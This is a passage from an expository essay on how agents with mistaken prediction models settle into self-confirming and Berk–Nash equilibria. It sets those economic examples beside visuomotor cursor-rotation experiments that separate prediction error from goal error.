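The pattern continues forever, and they block each other every time. In the long run, each correctly believes that the other takes each side half the time, but neither notices that their moves always match. Each expects a better than even chance of getting past but never gets past. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real people would keep using this method once the cycle became obvious.

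Garrabrant thought such a loop needs to lose information, but that loss doesn't guarantee that the players' choices will settle. Suppose the first player wants to be on the same side as the second, while the second wants to be on a different side. Whatever sides they take, one of them wants to switch, although both use ordinary choice rules that ignore part of the prediction map. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a side at random with equal chances. Their correct predictions are then about probabilities, and either player may still get a bad result.

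### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens the requirement that every prediction be correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players act this way. The beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened if a player had acted differently. The agent that always takes option A is a one-player example.

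The 2009 paper on the Lucas critique gives an example with two countries and a foreign investor. An international agency that cares about the total welfare of all three decides whether the countries should offer investors a monopoly. Under a monopoly, a unit of investment is worth 1 to the country that receives it and 2 to the investor; under competition, it is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor. The investor has two units, which it normally splits between the countries.

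The agency tells both countries to grant monopolies. In 10% of periods, one government refuses, and the investor puts both units into the other country. The two governments never refuse at the same time.

| Countries granting a monopoly | How often | Welfare from a country that grants one | Welfare from a country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 3 | – |
| One | 10% | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | Never | – | 4 |

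Granting a monopoly appears to produce an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 per period, and refusing one appears to produce nothing. The agency therefore keeps its policy, and its observations always match its beliefs. But if neither country granted a monopoly, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would still invest in both. Total welfare would then be 8 in every period instead of 6.

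If the two governments refused independently, each 10% of the time, both would refuse in only 1% of periods, so the agency would learn slowly. It could find its mistake faster by thinking about the investor's payoffs, since the investor does better by investing under competition than by not investing at all. Knowing why an action leads to an outcome can therefore make up for some of an agent's missing experience.

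The monopoly outcome is also possible in a Nash equilibrium, if the investor really would refuse to invest without monopolies. Some self-confirming outcomes aren't possible in any Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine's survey discusses a three-player game, due to Fudenberg and David Kreps, with this structure:

- The first player can continue or stop. If the first continues, the second can continue or stop.
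- If both continue, each gets 1.
- If either stops, a third player gives 3 to one of them and nothing to the other, without knowing which of them stopped.

Suppose the first player believes that the third would favour the second, and the second believes that the third would favour the first. Both continue, so the third player never moves and neither of the first two sees evidence against their belief. But the two beliefs can't both be right. If the first two players agreed that the third would favour the first with probability p, they would both continue only if 3p ≤ 1 and 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, which is impossible because p would have to be at most 1/3 and at least 2/3.

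This gap disappears when players can always tell who departed from the expected moves and their beliefs meet some further conditions. The 1993 paper derived that result from a more general theorem, which Kamada (2010) disproved with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*. Kamada repaired the theorem with a stricter condition and showed that the result still holds. The general link between learning and observation is now textbook material. In the lecture slides *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, Battigalli (2026) teaches that learning leads to Nash equilibrium only if players observe enough, and otherwise supports the weaker self-confirming equilibrium.

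Exploration helps in games too, but less with moves that are rarely possible. Suppose each player explores with probability 1/t in round t. A player who moves in every round explores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … times on average, a sum that grows without limit. A player who can move only when someone else explores will explore in round t with probability 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. The first player eventually learns what each move leads to, while the second may explore only once or twice. Players can therefore keep false beliefs about situations that are two unusual moves away from normal play.

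### Berk–Nash equilibrium

More exploration doesn't help if the agent never considers the true map. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) discusses an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and nothing the instructor says affects them. If she criticises every score below 50 and praises the rest, the criticised scores average 42 and the praised scores average 58, but the next scores average 50 in both cases.

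A more ordinary score usually follows an extreme one, a pattern called regression to the mean. The instructor instead assumes that the next score equals the last one plus the effect of her feedback, so she concludes that criticism adds 8 points and praise takes away 8. She uses both all the time, and more data only makes her more confident in this conclusion. In equilibrium, she criticises even some above-average performances, and only the harm to her reputation from misdescribing them keeps her from criticising more.

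Esponda and Pouzo represent such an agent by a set of prediction maps that she considers possible, which may leave out the true one. A Berk–Nash equilibrium meets two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs.
- Each player believes only in the maps that come closest to the truth among those they consider possible.

Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the agent's actions in proportion to how often it takes each one. The best-fitting map can therefore change when the agent acts differently.

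In one numerical example, a seller with no competitors and no costs charges either 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. She believes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside the ranges she considers.

If she always charged 2, the best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3. She would then predict sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so she would switch to it. If she always charged 10, she would earn 20, but every line that fitted her sales would predict revenue above 50 at a price of 2, so she would switch back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3.

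| Price | Predicted sales | Predicted revenue | True average sales | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 34 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 2 | 20 |

She predicts revenue of 66.7 from both prices, so she is willing to charge either. Her actual revenue over all periods also averages (35 × 68 + 20) / 36 = 66.7, so her average disappointment is zero. Yet both predictions are wrong, and she earns 48 less than she could whenever she charges 10.

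The example works only if the seller never questions her set of maps. Sales at the high price fall 4.7 short of her prediction on average, while random variation has a standard deviation of only 1, so a seller who checked would find the fault after a few tries. The theory best describes agents who are firmly attached to a model or rarely test it.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn in this way settles down, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When the true map is among those the agents consider, the result is a Nash equilibrium if the evidence leaves only one map open, and a self-confirming equilibrium if it leaves several. An agent with a wrong model can still choose the right action. In another of their examples, a worker believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate, when the rate rises with income. She still works exactly the right amount if she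 estimates how her tax bill changes around her present income.

### Desired, predicted and actual movements

These economic agents revise their maps by comparing predictions with results. A person can also learn from the gap between the result and the goal, and experiments on arm and hand movements separate this error from the error in prediction.

Neuroscientists often explain the control of movement with a comparator account, which distinguishes between desired, predicted and actual states. The desired state is where the hand or cursor should go. An inverse model computes the motor commands that should take it there, and a forward model predicts where those commands will take it. The brain then compares the actual state with the other two. If the actual state differs from the desired one, the movement missed its goal, and if it differs from the predicted one, the forward model was wrong.

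The two errors usually occur together. Mazzoni and Krakauer, in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), separated them by having people reach their goal while the forward model's prediction failed. Eighteen people moved a cursor by turning their wrists, aiming at one of eight targets spaced 45° apart in a ring. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path by 45° anticlockwise.

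One group got no advice and gradually learned to compensate. The other group made two movements with the rotation and missed by about 45°. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told this group to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the cursor would land on the correct one. The advice worked immediately, but as the participants continued, the cursor drifted further clockwise of the correct target.

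Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift by the prediction error. When people aim at the neighbouring target, the forward model predicts that the cursor will go there, but it goes to the correct target instead. The table shows what happens as unconscious adaptation pushes the hand 15° further clockwise, with all directions measured clockwise from the correct target:

| | At first | After 15° of adaptation |
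|---|---|---|
| Aim, and predicted cursor position | 45° | 45° |
| Direction of the hand | 45° | 60° |
| Actual cursor position | 0° | 15° |
| Distance from the goal | 0° | 15° |
| Prediction error | 45° | 30° |

The adaptation reduces the prediction error but takes the cursor away from the goal. Over the first 24 movements, the group with the strategy adapted about as fast as the group without one. When the experimenters told the strategy group to stop using it and aim straight at the correct target, they missed by 19° instead of 45°, so they had learned part of the rotation. They also kept making errors after the rotation ended. When the same people used the strategy without the rotation, they could drop it at once with no lasting effect. All of them were frustrated that they were getting worse, and none realised that the cursor was getting closer to where they were aiming.

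The participants in effect had two prediction maps. They consciously expected that aiming at the neighbouring target would put the cursor on the correct one, and at first it did. Their forward model predicted a different result from the same movement. Revising the forward model's prediction alone would have removed the error without any drift. Instead, their movements changed so that the cursor came closer to where the forward model predicted, much as agents in active inference act to make their predictions come true.

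### Later work on the cursor experiment

The drift stops before the prediction error is gone. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) had 30 people use the strategy for 320 movements, nearly four times as many as in the original experiment. They also varied whether people could see the neighbouring circles they were aiming at.

| Neighbouring circles | Largest average drift | Average error at the end |
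|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° |
| Visible until the hand moved | 10.0° | 5.9° |
| Never visible | 3.2° | 1.0° |

The drift was largest when people had a clear mark to aim at. Taylor and Ivry suggest that the mark stands in for the predicted position, so that without the mark the prediction error is less certain and people learn less from it.

The group that could always see the circles drifted and then recovered. Taylor and Ivry explain this with a model in which two kinds of learning happen at once. Unconscious adaptation responds to the prediction error, while the conscious aim is adjusted according to the distance from the goal. Someone who has adapted by 20°, for example, can hit the target by aiming 25° away instead of 45°. When the rotation ended and the group aimed straight at the target, they still missed by 19.2°, which supports the idea that they had kept their adaptation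 and changed their aim to offset it.

Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, whose authors include Krakauer, challenge the idea that unconscious learning follows only the prediction error. They compare two formulas for how much people eventually adapt without awareness, where p is a constant that depends on how fast they learn and forget:

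- If they learn from prediction error: adaptation = p × rotation
- If they learn from distance from the goal: adaptation = p × (rotation − conscious correction)

In earlier data, unconscious adaptation stayed at about 10° for rotations of 20°, 40° and 60°, although the first formula predicts that it would triple. The second formula fits these data because people's conscious corrections grew almost as much as the rotation did. Albert and colleagues then increased the rotation for 37 people in steps of 15°, which made conscious corrections grow more slowly. Unconscious adaptation then grew with the rotation, as the second formula predicts.

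Albert and colleagues had estimated the conscious correction by subtracting unconscious adaptation from the total, which could have favoured the second formula. But they got nearly the same predictions when they used the total instead. The evidence for learning from the goal is therefore strong in ordinary versions of the task, but such learning can't explain the drift in the 2006 experiment, which began when the cursor was already on target. They conclude that people learn from both errors when they can see several marks, and that the two errors can then lead to corrections in opposite directions.

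Other papers also complicate the original explanation. *Imprecise perception of hand position during early motor adaptation* (2024) used a similar strategy and predicted that errors would grow over four reaches, but found a small error on the first reach (median about 2.5°) that then shrank. Four reaches may be too few to show the drift, since it peaked after about 64 movements in Taylor and Ivry's first group. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) proposes that unconscious adaptation serves to realign people's sense of where their hand is. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* argues that people unconsciously learn to select different movements as well as to carry out the selected ones more accurately.

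Philosophers of action have taken up these experiments because the participants' strategies are conscious intentions. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* describes the strategies as the product of practical reasoning about the task. In the 2006 experiment, hitting the correct target was the participants' end, and aiming at its neighbour was a means. Their conscious attention stayed on the end, but the unconscious learning made them more accurate at the means.
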